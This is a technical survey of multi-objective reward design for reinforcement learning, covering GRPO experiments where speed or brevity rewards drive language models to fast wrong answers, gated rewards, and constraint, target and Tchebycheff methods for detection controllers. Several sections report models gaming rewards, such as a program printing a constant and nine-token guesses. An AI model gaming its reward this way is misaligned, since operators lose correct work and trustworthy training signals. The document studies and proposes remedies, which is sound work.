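Both actions earn both rewards with the same probability, η, so those cases don't affect which action has the higher average reward. In the remaining cases, the quick action always earns one reward, while the careful action earns one only with probability ρ. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and the two rewards simply added, the quick action averages 1.10 and the careful one 1.01, even though the quick action is correct only 10% of the time and the careful one 91%.

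The theorem concerns group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Li, Woo and colleagues prove that GRPO drives the probability of the quick action to 1, whatever the starting probabilities. The theorem requires that the reward rule be symmetric, that the reward be higher for one success than for none, and that a further success never lower it. It also requires that η and ρ both be below 1 and that each group have at least two responses.

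The proof also assumes a simplified form of training. The learner repeatedly faces the same decision, stores a separate preference for each action instead of using a neural network, and makes the average update at every step, without sampling noise. The result describes the limit of infinite training, which can take many updates to approach. In one case with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the quick action needed a million updates to reach 99%.

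The quick action earns more reward, so a good optimiser should choose it. But in an example that starts with a 45% chance of the careful action and a 5% chance of the quick one, training first makes the careful action more likely and only later switches to the quick one. A designer who checked early would therefore see accuracy improving.

Whether the outcome counts as reward hacking depends on the true objective. If the operator values correctness at w_P and speed at w_A, the careful action is better whenever ρ·w_P > w_A. The ratio w_P/w_A must therefore exceed about 1.1 when ρ = 0.9 and about 3.3 when ρ = 0.3. If the operator values the two equally, choosing the quick action is not reward hacking.

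### Fast programs and short answers

Li, Woo and colleagues tested this on programming and mathematics problems, using Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. A program received the speed reward only if it ran in under 60 milliseconds on every test. The table shows the average running time and pass@4, the share of problems the model solves in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@4 | Running time | Qwen3-4B, pass@4 | Running time |
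|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.176 | 137 ms | 0.459 | 383 ms |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 359 ms | 0.593 | 486 ms |
| Correctness plus speed | 0.096 | 12 ms | 0.350 | 63 ms |
| Speed pays only if correct | 0.355 | 307 ms | 0.595 | 434 ms |

Adding the speed reward left both models worse at programming than before training. In one published example, the program prints a constant without reading its input. The larger model's result is more mixed than its pass@4 suggests, because the share of programs that were both correct and faster than a human-written reference rose from 16.4% with correctness-only training to 20.1% with the speed reward added. That result might be acceptable to an operator who has no use for slow programs.

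One test on math problems rewarded answers shorter than 200 tokens (pieces of words), and another rewarded negative final answers. The second reward is deliberately flawed, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table shows pass@4.

| Training reward | 1.7B, short | 4B, short | 1.7B, negative | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
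| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Extra reward pays only if correct | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With equal weights and the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B's answers shrank to an average of nine tokens, just enough for a guess in the required format. When training rewarded only correctness, they averaged 310 tokens.

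Cutting the extra reward's weight to 0.1 worked in one of the four settings, which used the larger model and the flawed negative-answer reward. On the smaller model, the same weight only delayed the collapse.

The Lagrangian version adjusts the weight during training to meet a limit. Here the limit required at least half of the answers to be short or negative, but set no minimum for accuracy. Once the model met the limit, the extra weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The Qwen models still did not recover, probably because by then they produced almost nothing but short guesses, which left no careful solutions to reinforce. The Lagrangian version did better with brevity on two Llama models, where single-attempt accuracy stayed above 0.6, against 0.766 for correctness-only training, but it failed on both with negative answers.

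Equal weights did not always cause a collapse either. Llama-3.1-8B learned to reason within a limit of 128 tokens and kept an accuracy of roughly 0.6, close to the 0.627 it reached when only correct answers earned the brevity reward. By contrast, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the negative-answer reward matched correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to an accuracy of 0.044.

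Low accuracy can also make a collapse hard to notice. On problems that Llama-3.2-3B mostly failed, equal weights cut its answers to about eight tokens but lowered accuracy only from 20.1% to 17.2%.

### When the weights are not to blame

One can check from the published rates whether the weights themselves favoured the collapsed models. For Qwen3-4B, the calculation multiplies the shares of correct and short answers by their respective weights and adds the results.

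| Trained model | Correct | Short | Score at equal weights (1 and 1) | Score at 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 20.7% | 100% | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.0% | 100% | 1.20 | 0.28 |
| Brevity pays only if correct | 43.8% | 70.5% | 1.14 | 0.46 |

The guessing model earns the highest reward at equal weights, so training optimized the reward as designed. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, guessing earns far less than the correctness-only model, but training still produced guessing. Those weights were reasonable, and the training method failed to find a policy that scored well under them.

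### How standardisation cancels a small weight

GRPO does not use the reward directly. It subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, so that each response gets a standardised score. If K of n responses earn the same reward and the rest earn nothing, each successful response scores

√((n − K)/K).

Suppose one of eight responses is short, all eight are wrong, and brevity has weight w. The average reward is w/8 and the standard deviation is w√7/8, so the short response gets a normalized score of √7 ≈ 2.65. The weight cancels out, so the score is the same whether w is 1 or 0.001.

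The weight matters only when the group also contains a correct response:

| Group of eight | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Each remaining response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short, none correct, any weight | – | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| One correct, one short, equal weights | 1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| One correct, one short, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.63 | −0.08 | −0.42 |

In the last row, the small weight works as intended, and the short, wrong response scores slightly below average. But groups with no correct response are common on hard problems. If each response has a 5% chance of being correct, about the accuracy Qwen3-4B had before training, about 66% of groups of eight contain no correct response, and the share is higher if some problems are harder than others.

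Li, Woo and colleagues calculated how large the speed weight can be relative to the correctness weight before their model learner chooses the quick action. They assumed that no attempt can earn both rewards.

| ρ | Limit without standardisation | With standardisation, starting 85% careful | With standardisation, starting 60% quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
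| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found down to 0.001 |

Standardisation makes small weights safer on easy tasks but much less safe on hard ones. A training set usually contains both kinds of task, so there may be no single weight that is safe for the whole set.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation restores the meaning of the weight but does not remove the payoff difference. GRPO without this division still collapsed at equal weights, with a pass@4 of 0.212 for Qwen3-4B in the brevity test. Li, Woo and colleagues did not try this version with a small weight, which would have tested the explanation directly.

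Standardising each reward separately before adding them did not solve the problem either, and gave 0.217 on the same test. A weak penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the collapse, and a strong one kept the model from learning much.

Accuracy can also fall when the training method does not compare results within groups. In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares results with a learned estimate of the return. They rewarded correct answers and staying under 8,000 tokens. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 53.4% to 43.6%, while the share of answers within the limit rose from 56.7% to 76.9%. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they do not separate the effect of the length reward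 from that of PPO.

The same method did not reduce accuracy in other experiments. With an extra reward for making fewer calls to outside tools, average accuracy rose from 84.2% to 86.3%, although the number of calls fell by almost three quarters. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the length reward also improved in mathematics, from 39.4% to 45.8%.

Li, Guo and colleagues likewise shortened answers without a collapse in their video experiments. Reinforcement learning with a Lagrangian weight on length raised accuracy from 38.2% to 40.2% and cut answers from 1,174 tokens to 556. They warn that a strong length penalty can force a model to be brief before it has learned to be accurate. Their own model had already learned the task from examples, and its accuracy reward gave partial credit for time spans that overlapped the right answer. Both should reduce how often a whole group of answers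 earns no accuracy reward.

A designer can also reduce the weight on brevity once the model has mostly learned it. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) lowers the length weight as the average length reward nears its maximum. Averaged over three training runs, stronger versions of this adjustment gave more correct answers and lower length rewards. The method needs accurate length rewards, because randomly setting some of them to zero makes the model appear further from the maximum than it is.

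### Paying for speed only when the answer is correct

The remedy that Li, Woo and colleagues propose is a gate, which makes the speed reward depend on correctness:

reward = correct × (1 + λ × fast) / (1 + λ).

Both "correct" and "fast" are 0 or 1, and λ sets the size of the speed bonus. At λ = 1, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 regardless of speed, a correct but slow answer gets 0.5, and a correct and fast answer gets 1.

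In the model with three actions, GRPO with this reward converges to the careful action for any positive λ and any starting probabilities, provided that ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. A fast, wrong response now gets the lowest reward in its group, so standardisation can never give it a positive score.

The gate also has to reward answers that are correct but slow. Li, Woo and colleagues tried a stricter rule that rewarded an answer only if it was both correct and short. Qwen3-4B again answered in nine tokens, with a pass@4 of 0.219. The stricter rule gives no reward for a careful long solution but sometimes rewards a short guess.

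With the gate, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 175 tokens, 44% fewer than with correctness-only training, and pass@4 fell from 0.634 to 0.581. On Qwen3-1.7B, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31.0% for correctness-only training. The gate therefore prevented the collapse, but training for brevity still reduced accuracy somewhat.

Someone has to decide which reward the gate protects. Li, Woo and colleagues automate this decision by training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes the model's starting behaviour least. Their method chose correctness in every test, but a small change in behaviour does not prove that a reward is trustworthy. The operator of a detection system should already know that detection takes priority over latency and energy.

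If every response in a group is wrong, the gate gives them all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Yuan and colleagues object that this discards useful differences between wrong answers. They instead standardise the two rewards separately and weaken the speed score when it conflicts with the correctness score:

combined score = correctness score × (1 − tanh(α × |speed score| / |correctness score|)).

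Tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and α sets the influence of speed. For a correctness score of −1, a speed score of 2 and α = 1, a plain sum gives +1 and would reinforce a wrong answer, whereas this formula gives about −0.04. With PPO, the formula raised average mathematics accuracy from 43.6% to 56.6% and slightly increased the share of answers within the length limit.

### A search agent with five reward terms

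Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar failure in a reward with more terms. Verma trained a four-billion-parameter language model to answer questions using a search tool. The reward was the sum of a score for the answer and a score for basing it on the retrieved text, minus penalties for tool use, repeated searches and invalid commands.

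Verma writes that the reward kept rising after step 1,302 while accuracy fell, but the accompanying timeline shows the two diverging earlier. Average accuracy dropped from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, when the training score was about 0.50 and 88% of answers appeared to rest on retrieved text. The timeline lists a collapse at step 1,302, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Doubling that limit did not help, and the collapse returned at step 1,416.

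Verma's fix was a smooth gate:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − penalties).

F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, grounding is the score for using retrieved text, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The gate's multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 at an F1 of 1, so the model still gets some feedback on how it searched when its answer is partly correct.

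Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking, but the ablations, which remove one part at a time, suggest that it improved training without being essential. A later version without the gate performed worse but did not collapse. Rewarding answers alone also failed in Verma's experiments, where the model made many useless searches and collapsed by about step 600, whereas correctness-only training was dependable in the experiments by Li, Woo and colleagues. Removing the cost terms is therefore a useful comparison but not always a safe fallback.

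Another weakness of Verma's formula is that it gates penalties as well as bonuses, so a completely wrong answer receives no penalty, however many searches it used. If the penalties exceed the grounding score by 1.5, a perfect answer earns 1 − 0.731 × 1.5 = −0.10, less than the 0 for a wrong one. This example is calculated from the formula, and Verma did not report such a case. A designer can avoid the problem by limiting the total penalty or by giving a bonus for low resource use, as Li, Woo and colleagues do.

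### What carries over to detection controllers

None of these experiments trained a detection controller, so applying their results to one is an inference from how the rewards work. The argument comparing average rewards should still apply, because it does not depend on the kind of network. A video controller that picks a small detector saves time on every frame, while a large detector improves accuracy only on frames where the small one misses something. If the reward gives too much weight to the time saved, any method that maximises it well will choose the small detector.

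The standardisation argument depends on the algorithm. A deep Q-network, as in the systems of Guo and colleagues and Jamshidi and colleagues, normally learns from rewards at their original scale, so a weight of 0.1 stays small. Methods that adjust action probabilities directly often standardise scores over a batch of decisions. If 1% of a gateway's connections are hostile, 53% of batches of 64 connections contain no attack. Apart from false alarms, only the latency and energy terms vary within such a batch, and standardisation enlarges their differences however small their weights are. Larger batches mostly solve this, since a batch of 1,000 almost always contains an attack.

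A detection controller should also recover from an early preference for speed more easily than a language model would. The controller may have only four responses or 80 configurations to choose from, and random exploration keeps trying all of them. A language model that has stopped writing long solutions is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

The guarantee for the gated reward relies on the careful action being both correct and fast as often as the quick one, which is rarely true of a large detector. If a frame counts as fast when it takes less than 60 milliseconds, then in Gao and colleagues' road-traffic measurements Faster R-CNN at 480P is fast and Mask R-CNN at 1080P is not. With accuracy in place of "correct", their gated rewards at λ = 1 are 0.599 and 0.861/2 = 0.431, respectively. Mask R-CNN, the more accurate setting, earns the higher reward only if λ is below about 0.44.

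Rare attacks make this worse. In the earlier example with 1% hostile connections, the gateway that never raises an alarm would receive the speed bonus on every correct decision, for an average reward of 0.99 per connection at λ = 1. The detector, if it counts as slow, would average 0.497 and score higher than that gateway only if λ is below about 0.005. Counting each attack as 100 normal connections raises that limit to about 0.98. The gate therefore has to depend on a detection term that already gives missed attacks enough weight. It also needs labels, because a gate based on the detector's own confidence would reward fast, confident mistakes.

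A team can check whether the easier term has displaced accuracy by training a second controller on the detection term alone and scoring both controllers with the full reward. If the detection-only controller scores higher, the first controller's training missed a higher-scoring policy, and the team should examine the algorithm before changing the weights. If it scores lower but the operator would still rather deploy it, the reward gives speed too much weight.

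## Constraints, targets, priorities and sets of policies in place of fixed weights

If a reward gives speed too much weight, the designer can lower the weight and train again. But operators often do not want to trade accuracy for speed at a fixed rate. A requirement such as "125 milliseconds on average" does not specify how much accuracy to give up for each second saved, so a designer who turns it into a weight has to guess which weight will meet it. Some methods take the requirement itself as an input. Others train several policies and let the operator compare them before choosing one.

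### Learning a weight from a limit

The operator's request might be

maximise D, subject to L ≤ T and E ≤ B,

where D, L and E are the average detection score, delay and energy per frame, and T and B are limits. The usual way to solve such a problem is to form its *Lagrangian*:

D − λ(L − T) − μ(E − B).

The two *multipliers*, λ and μ, are weights that can't be negative. If they stayed fixed, this would be an ordinary weighted reward, because no action changes λT or μB. Instead, the system updates them after each period of operation:

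new λ = λ + η(L − T), or 0 if that is negative.

The same rule updates μ, using E and B. The step size η sets how fast each multiplier changes. With these updates, the weight on delay rises while the controller is too slow and falls while it is faster than required.

The example below uses two settings from road-traffic measurements by Gao and colleagues, who did not train their controller this way. Mask R-CNN reaches an accuracy of 0.8614 in 171 milliseconds at 1080P, and 0.7807 in 110 milliseconds at 480P. The energy figures are invented, at 7 joules for 1080P and 5 joules for 480P. The limits are 125 milliseconds and 8 joules. Delay is in seconds, η is 5, λ starts at 1.2 and μ at 0.

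| Period | λ | Higher-scoring setting | Delay minus limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.200 | 1080P | +0.046 | 1.200 + 5 × 0.046 = 1.430 |
| 2 | 1.430 | 480P | −0.015 | 1.430 − 5 × 0.015 = 1.355 |
| 3 | 1.355 | 480P | −0.015 | 1.280 |
| 4 | 1.280 | 1080P | +0.046 | 1.510 |

Energy stays below its limit throughout, so μ stays at zero and energy has no effect on the choice. λ moves back and forth across 0.0807 / 0.061 = 1.32, the weight at which the two settings tie. In the long run the controller uses 1080P in about a quarter of the periods, a mixture that no fixed weight would uniquely select, for an average accuracy of 0.80 at 125 milliseconds.

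Limits also avoid counting energy twice. If carbon intensity is constant, a limit on energy and a limit on emissions restrict the same quantity, and only the tighter one needs a multiplier above zero. Limits can also restrict the share of slow frames. If the constrained quantity is 1 for a frame that takes more than 140 milliseconds and 0 for any other, limiting its average to 0.01 requires at least 99% of frames to finish in time. This limits the 99th percentile of delay, which a reward for average delay cannot do. Critical and routine tasks can each have their own limit.

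### How much easier limits are to tune

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed weights are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. In one experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier, and 15 of them reached the target. The classifier was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest.

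Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well find a fixed weight that works, so the experiment shows only that a step size is easier to choose than a weight. That can still save a lot of training. In another experiment, finding a suitable penalty for a network with half its parameters removed took seven training runs, while adding a multiplier lengthened a single run by less than 2%.

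They also argue that stated limits improve accountability. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. If a team raises a stated limit from 125 to 150 milliseconds, everyone can see what it has given up.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties rather than limits for preferences without a clear threshold. For a gateway on mains power, the energy penalty can reasonably be the market price of electricity, while a camera that has to last until its next recharge has an energy budget. A limit can also be impossible to meet, in which case the multiplier often keeps growing, which is at least a useful warning.

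Multipliers can oscillate or diverge during training, particularly when the system estimates the constrained quantity from small samples. Ramirez and colleagues show this with a problem whose best answer lies in a dent in the trade-off curve, as 720P does among Gao and colleagues' settings. In this problem, fixed weights reach only the two ends of the curve, and the plain multiplier update rule does not converge. A damped version of the rule found the right answer for all eight limits they tried, but the damping also has to be tuned. A controller that meets a limit in training may not meet it on new data.

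### When the multiplier has to keep running

In the camera example, a team that stopped training and froze λ would get a poor policy. With λ at 1.43, the controller would use 480P for every frame and leave 15 milliseconds unused. With λ at 1.28, it would use 1080P for every frame and exceed the limit.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an even starker example of the problem. An agent moves between a base and two places that it has to monitor. From the base it must go to one of the two places, and from either place it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each monitored place and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves this task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three locations.

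Suppose that a step at the base earns 1 and a step at the two places earns λ₁ and λ₂.

- If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the base whenever it can, which is half the time. Nothing makes it divide the other half evenly, and if one multiplier is larger, it never visits the other place.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the best policy stays at the first place forever.
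- If both equal 1, every policy earns the same, including the right one.

Sometimes no choice of weights makes the desired policy the only optimal one. This could happen when a server must guarantee each of two cameras a share of its time.

The remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the system draws random multipliers and the controller learns the best policy for each combination. In operation, the multipliers start at zero and the update rule changes them after each period, while the trained network stays the same. The multipliers then serve as a memory of where the agent has been. If it has visited the second place too little, λ₂ has grown, and the controller switches to the policy that goes there.

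Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages then meet every limit with probability one, and that the objective comes close to the best possible. The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit by a margin and that training finds the best policy for each set of multipliers. In a simulation with four places and required shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 test runs met the requirements.

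The update rule in this design needs a measurement of every constrained quantity during operation. Delay and energy can be measured then, but accuracy usually can't, so it's safer to maximise accuracy under a delay limit than to minimise delay under an accuracy limit.

The memory can also lower accuracy after a delay that the controller did not cause. Suppose a network fault holds the delay at 300 milliseconds for ten periods, whatever the controller does. With the step size from the example, λ rises from 1.3 to about 10. If the controller can use all of Gao and colleagues' settings, it then spends the next 27 periods on settings less accurate than Mask R-CNN at 480P to make up for the delay. These figures are calculated from the update rule, not observed. Capping λ would shorten the recovery, but the long-run guarantee would no longer hold.

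### A delay limit in an edge system

*Safe Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Aware Edge-Device Collaborative DNN Inference* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a multiplier to systems that split a neural network between a device and a server. The device runs the early layers and uploads the result. Running more layers on the device uses more of its energy but makes the original image harder to reconstruct from the upload. For one image network, the similarity score between the original and the reconstruction was 0.99 when the split came after layer 2 and 0.35 when it came after layer 14.

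Wang and colleagues train controllers to reduce energy use and privacy loss under a limit on long-term average delay. They argue that a limit on every task would force the system to reserve resources for the worst case, while an average allows occasional slow results. They also warn that penalizing violations in the reward can make training unstable. In their simulations, the controllers consistently met strict delay limits and balanced energy and privacy better than the alternatives.

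The multiplier sets only the weight on delay, so someone still has to decide how much energy a given loss of privacy is worth. A limit also protects only the quantity it covers, which is why accuracy could collapse under a limit on answer length in Li, Woo and colleagues' language-model experiments.

### Rewarding closeness to a target

Architecture search, the automated design of neural networks, uses a reward that contains the desired latency. MnasNet, a search method from Google, multiplied a network's accuracy by a power of its latency relative to a target. Its successor TuNAS used a sum instead:

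accuracy + β|T/T₀ − 1|.

Here T is the measured latency, T₀ is the target and β is a negative number. The penalty is zero at the target and grows in both directions, so a network that is 10% too fast loses as much as one that is 10% too slow.

Penalising speed makes some sense in a search for a single network. Larger networks are usually more accurate, so a network that finishes well before the target could probably have been larger and more accurate. The designer also runs the search only once, before deployment. The same is true of related tools such as Galen, which Klein (2025) developed in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* to compress each layer of a network by a different amount, based on latencies measured on the target processor.

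A controller makes a new choice for every frame, and some frames are easy. Suppose that every setting has an accuracy of 1 on an empty road, the latency target is 100 milliseconds and β = −0.5. A small detector that takes 49 milliseconds earns a reward of 0.745, while a large one that takes 110 milliseconds earns 0.95. The controller would therefore choose the large detector, even though it is slower and no more accurate. If the controller could delay a finished result until 100 milliseconds had passed, it would earn a reward of 1.

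The formula does not enforce a maximum either. For three of Gao and colleagues' settings, the table compares it with a one-sided version that penalises only latency above the target.

| Setting | Accuracy | Delay | Absolute-value reward | One-sided reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, 480P | 0.781 | 110 ms | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Mask R-CNN, 360P | 0.746 | 90 ms | 0.696 | 0.746 |
| Faster R-CNN, 480P | 0.599 | 49 ms | 0.344 | 0.599 |

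The absolute-value reward gives a higher score to the setting that exceeds the target. No value of β changes the order of the first two rows, because both are 10 milliseconds from the target. The one-sided reward gives a higher score to the setting within the target, but only if β is more negative than about −0.35. Above the target, β is still a fixed weight on latency.

Targets fix one problem with weighted sums, which cannot select some configurations at any fixed penalty per second of latency. Mask R-CNN at 720P is one such configuration, but the absolute-value reward selects it when T₀ is 138 milliseconds and β = −0.5.

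### Putting one objective first

An operator may care about delay only once accuracy is good enough. A *lexicographic* rule compares options on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only if the first is the same. The strict form is rarely useful for detection, because a gain of 0.001 in accuracy would justify any delay.

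*Thresholded* lexicographic ordering, the method that Dornheim builds on, creates useful ties by ignoring any gain above a threshold. With an accuracy threshold of 0.80, three of Gao and colleagues' settings tie at 0.80: Mask R-CNN at 1080P, RetinaNet at 1080P and Mask R-CNN at 720P. The rule then picks the fastest, Mask R-CNN at 720P, which is what the operator who wanted "at least 0.80, then as fast as possible" asked for. If no option reaches the threshold, the rule picks the most accurate one, however slow.

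This rule fails when rewards accumulate over time. According to Dornheim, the method works only if each run ends and the objectives with thresholds give their rewards at the end. This is because the controller compares the threshold only with the return still to come, leaving out the reward it has already received.

Suppose a run has ten frames and the operator wants a total accuracy of at least 8. After the first frame, even the most accurate setting, 1080P, can add only 9 × 0.861 = 7.75. Because this is below 8, the controller uses 1080P for all nine remaining frames. On the first frame, every setting therefore leads to a total above 8, so the controller picks the fastest, which has an accuracy of 0.343. The run ends with a total of 8.09 after 1,565 milliseconds of processing. Using 720P throughout would have reached 8.10 in 1,380 milliseconds. These figures are calculated from the rule,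 without discounting or queues. Adding the accuracy earned so far to the state, and subtracting it from the threshold, would fix the problem.

### Saving energy within an accuracy tolerance

Alqahtani, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *ECORE*, use a rule of this kind without any reinforcement learning. Their gateway sends each image to one of several small computers, each running its own detector. They had measured the energy use and mean average precision of every pairing in advance, separately for images with 0, 1, 2, 3 and at least 4 objects. For each new image, the gateway

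1. estimates the number of objects;
2. looks up the highest precision that any pairing reached on images with that many objects;
3. keeps the pairings within a set tolerance of that figure;
4. picks the one that uses the least energy.

The rule works because easy images don't need a strong detector. In a preliminary test, a light detector matched a heavier one on images with one object and used about half the energy. On images with four or more objects, the heavier one had nearly twice the precision.

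The abstract reports 35% less energy use and 49% lower latency than accuracy-centred methods, with a 2% loss of accuracy. The detailed results are more mixed. The table shows energy use at a tolerance of 5 points, relative to a router that always picks the lowest-energy pairing. Accuracy loss is relative to the router that always picks the most accurate pairing for the object count.

| Router | Photos: extra energy | Photos: accuracy loss | Video: extra energy | Video: accuracy loss |
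|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate for the object count | 80% | – | 100% | – |
| *ECORE*, knowing the true count | 50% | under 1% | 85% | under 1% |
| *ECORE*, count from edges in the image | 45% | 2% | 138% | 14% |
| *ECORE*, count from the previous image | 37% | 9% | 100% | 4% |

The 45% and 37% figures are increases over the lowest-energy router, although the text describes them as savings. Compared with the most accurate router, the two practical versions used about 19% and 24% less energy on photos. On pedestrian video, one saved no energy and the other used more, although both were faster.

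The best router scored 79.95 on the video, so the 14% loss was at least 11 points, more than twice the tolerance. Alqahtani and colleagues prove that their rule finds the lowest-energy pairing within the tolerance, but the proof applies only to the precision figures in the table. In practice, the loss can exceed the tolerance if the gateway miscounts and consults the wrong part of the table, or if a pairing's precision on a particular street is lower than its figure there.

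The tolerance is also relative to the best available detector, so if every detector did badly in fog, the rule would still allow poor results. A fixed minimum would at least show that no pairing was good enough. The rule can optimize only one other objective, and Alqahtani and colleagues note that balancing energy against latency would require weights or a Pareto method.

### Training for many weights and choosing afterwards

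An operator who cannot state a limit in advance may still recognise a good compromise when shown one. A *preference-conditioned* policy can offer different compromises with a single network. Training draws new weights for each run, feeds them to the network along with the state, and uses them to calculate the reward. Afterwards the operator can change the weights and see how accuracy and delay change. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' controller works the same way, except that the update rule changes the weights instead of the operator. Dornheim's version takes thresholds as inputs instead of weights.

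Training one network to behave well at every setting is hard. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the point at which most methods apply the weights. If an action turns out 2 units better than expected for accuracy and 2 units worse for speed, the two cancel under equal weights, and training treats the action as if it had made no difference. They estimate that such cancellation removed 60 to 65% of the learning signal in their experiments.

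The method of Ambadkar and colleagues rescales each signal and limits how far it can change the policy before applying the weights and adding the signals up. On a simulated four-legged robot with two objectives, it reached a hypervolume of 2.88, against 1.17 for the best alternative. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible results a set of policies matches or beats. The method still uses weighted sums, which Ambadkar and colleagues concede cannot reach the dents in a front, but their results suggest that poor training can be a bigger obstacle. The rescaling has a drawback for the operator, because a weight on delay no longer corresponds to a fixed penalty per second.

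A good set of policies can also contain many bad ones. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on simulated problems in which a city divides its resources between competing needs. One method had the highest hypervolume on most problems, but on three problems with five objectives, only 9 to 22% of its solutions were undominated. For each of the rest, another of the method's solutions did at least as well on every objective and better on at least one.

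Jiang and colleagues also check whether raising the weight on an objective improves that objective. On a problem with 100 resources and 100 needs, replacing a simple network with one designed for graphs raised the hypervolume from 3.6 million to 14.2 million but lowered the score for following the weights from 0.86 to 0.67. A detection team should therefore measure accuracy and delay at a few dozen settings, remove the dominated ones, and offer the operator only the remaining settings.

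### Scoring by the worst shortfall

*Tchebycheff* scoring can select options that weighted sums miss. It starts from an ideal point that combines the best value of each objective, and measures how far an option falls short on each one. *Divide and Learn* (2026) gives the formula as

score = the largest value of wᵢ × |fᵢ − zᵢ|,

where fᵢ is the option's result on objective i, zᵢ is the ideal result and wᵢ is the weight. The lowest score wins, so only an option's worst weighted shortfall counts.

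The table applies this to Mask R-CNN at 1080P, 720P and 480P, with accuracies of 0.8614, 0.8102 and 0.7807. The ideal point is an accuracy of 0.8614 with a delay of 110 milliseconds, and the weights are 1 for accuracy and 1.4 per second of delay.

| Resolution | Accuracy shortfall | Delay shortfall | Sum | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1080P | 0 | 1.4 × 0.061 = 0.0854 | 0.0854 | 0.0854 |
| 720P | 0.0512 | 1.4 × 0.028 = 0.0392 | 0.0904 | 0.0512 |
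| 480P | 0.0807 | 0 | 0.0807 | 0.0807 |

A weighted sum selects 480P and ranks 720P last, whereas Tchebycheff scoring selects 720P for any delay weight between about 0.84 (0.0512 / 0.061) and 2.88 (0.0807 / 0.028).

A controller's best choice of resolution can depend on whether the score is computed for each frame or from averages across frames. Using 1080P for half the frames and 480P for the other half gives average shortfalls of 0.040 for accuracy and 0.043 for delay. If the score is the larger of these averages, the mixture gets 0.043, which is better than 720P's score. If the score is instead the larger shortfall on each frame, the mixture averages 0.083, which is worse than 720P's score. Standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards frame by frame, so it will favour 720P even if the operator cares only about averages.

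Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether non-linear scoring helps in practice. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) reports that a fixed Tchebycheff score often makes deep reinforcement learning unstable. This is plausible, since training responds only to the worst shortfall and changes direction abruptly when a different one becomes the worst. The paper's method blends the shortfalls smoothly when the objectives conflict and moves closer to the exact formula when they agree. With robots, it found policies in dents that weighted sums could not reach. Jiang and colleagues also found a smooth version more robust than weighted sums on fronts with dents, but it still struggled when the front also had gaps.

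In *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, smooth Tchebycheff scoring did worse than a weighted sum on a simulated running robot, with 19% less hypervolume and 18% less utility. The paper calls this result "comparably strong". It may be weak evidence about Tchebycheff scoring, because the formula as printed rewards the largest weighted gain instead of penalising the largest shortfall.

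*Harmony Harness* (2026), which evolves the software around language-model agents, points out that the advantage matters only if the objectives conflict. In the last generation of one experiment, a single design was best on both objectives, so there was no front to explore. Tchebycheff scoring still helped by rejecting new designs that improved one objective at the expense of the other.

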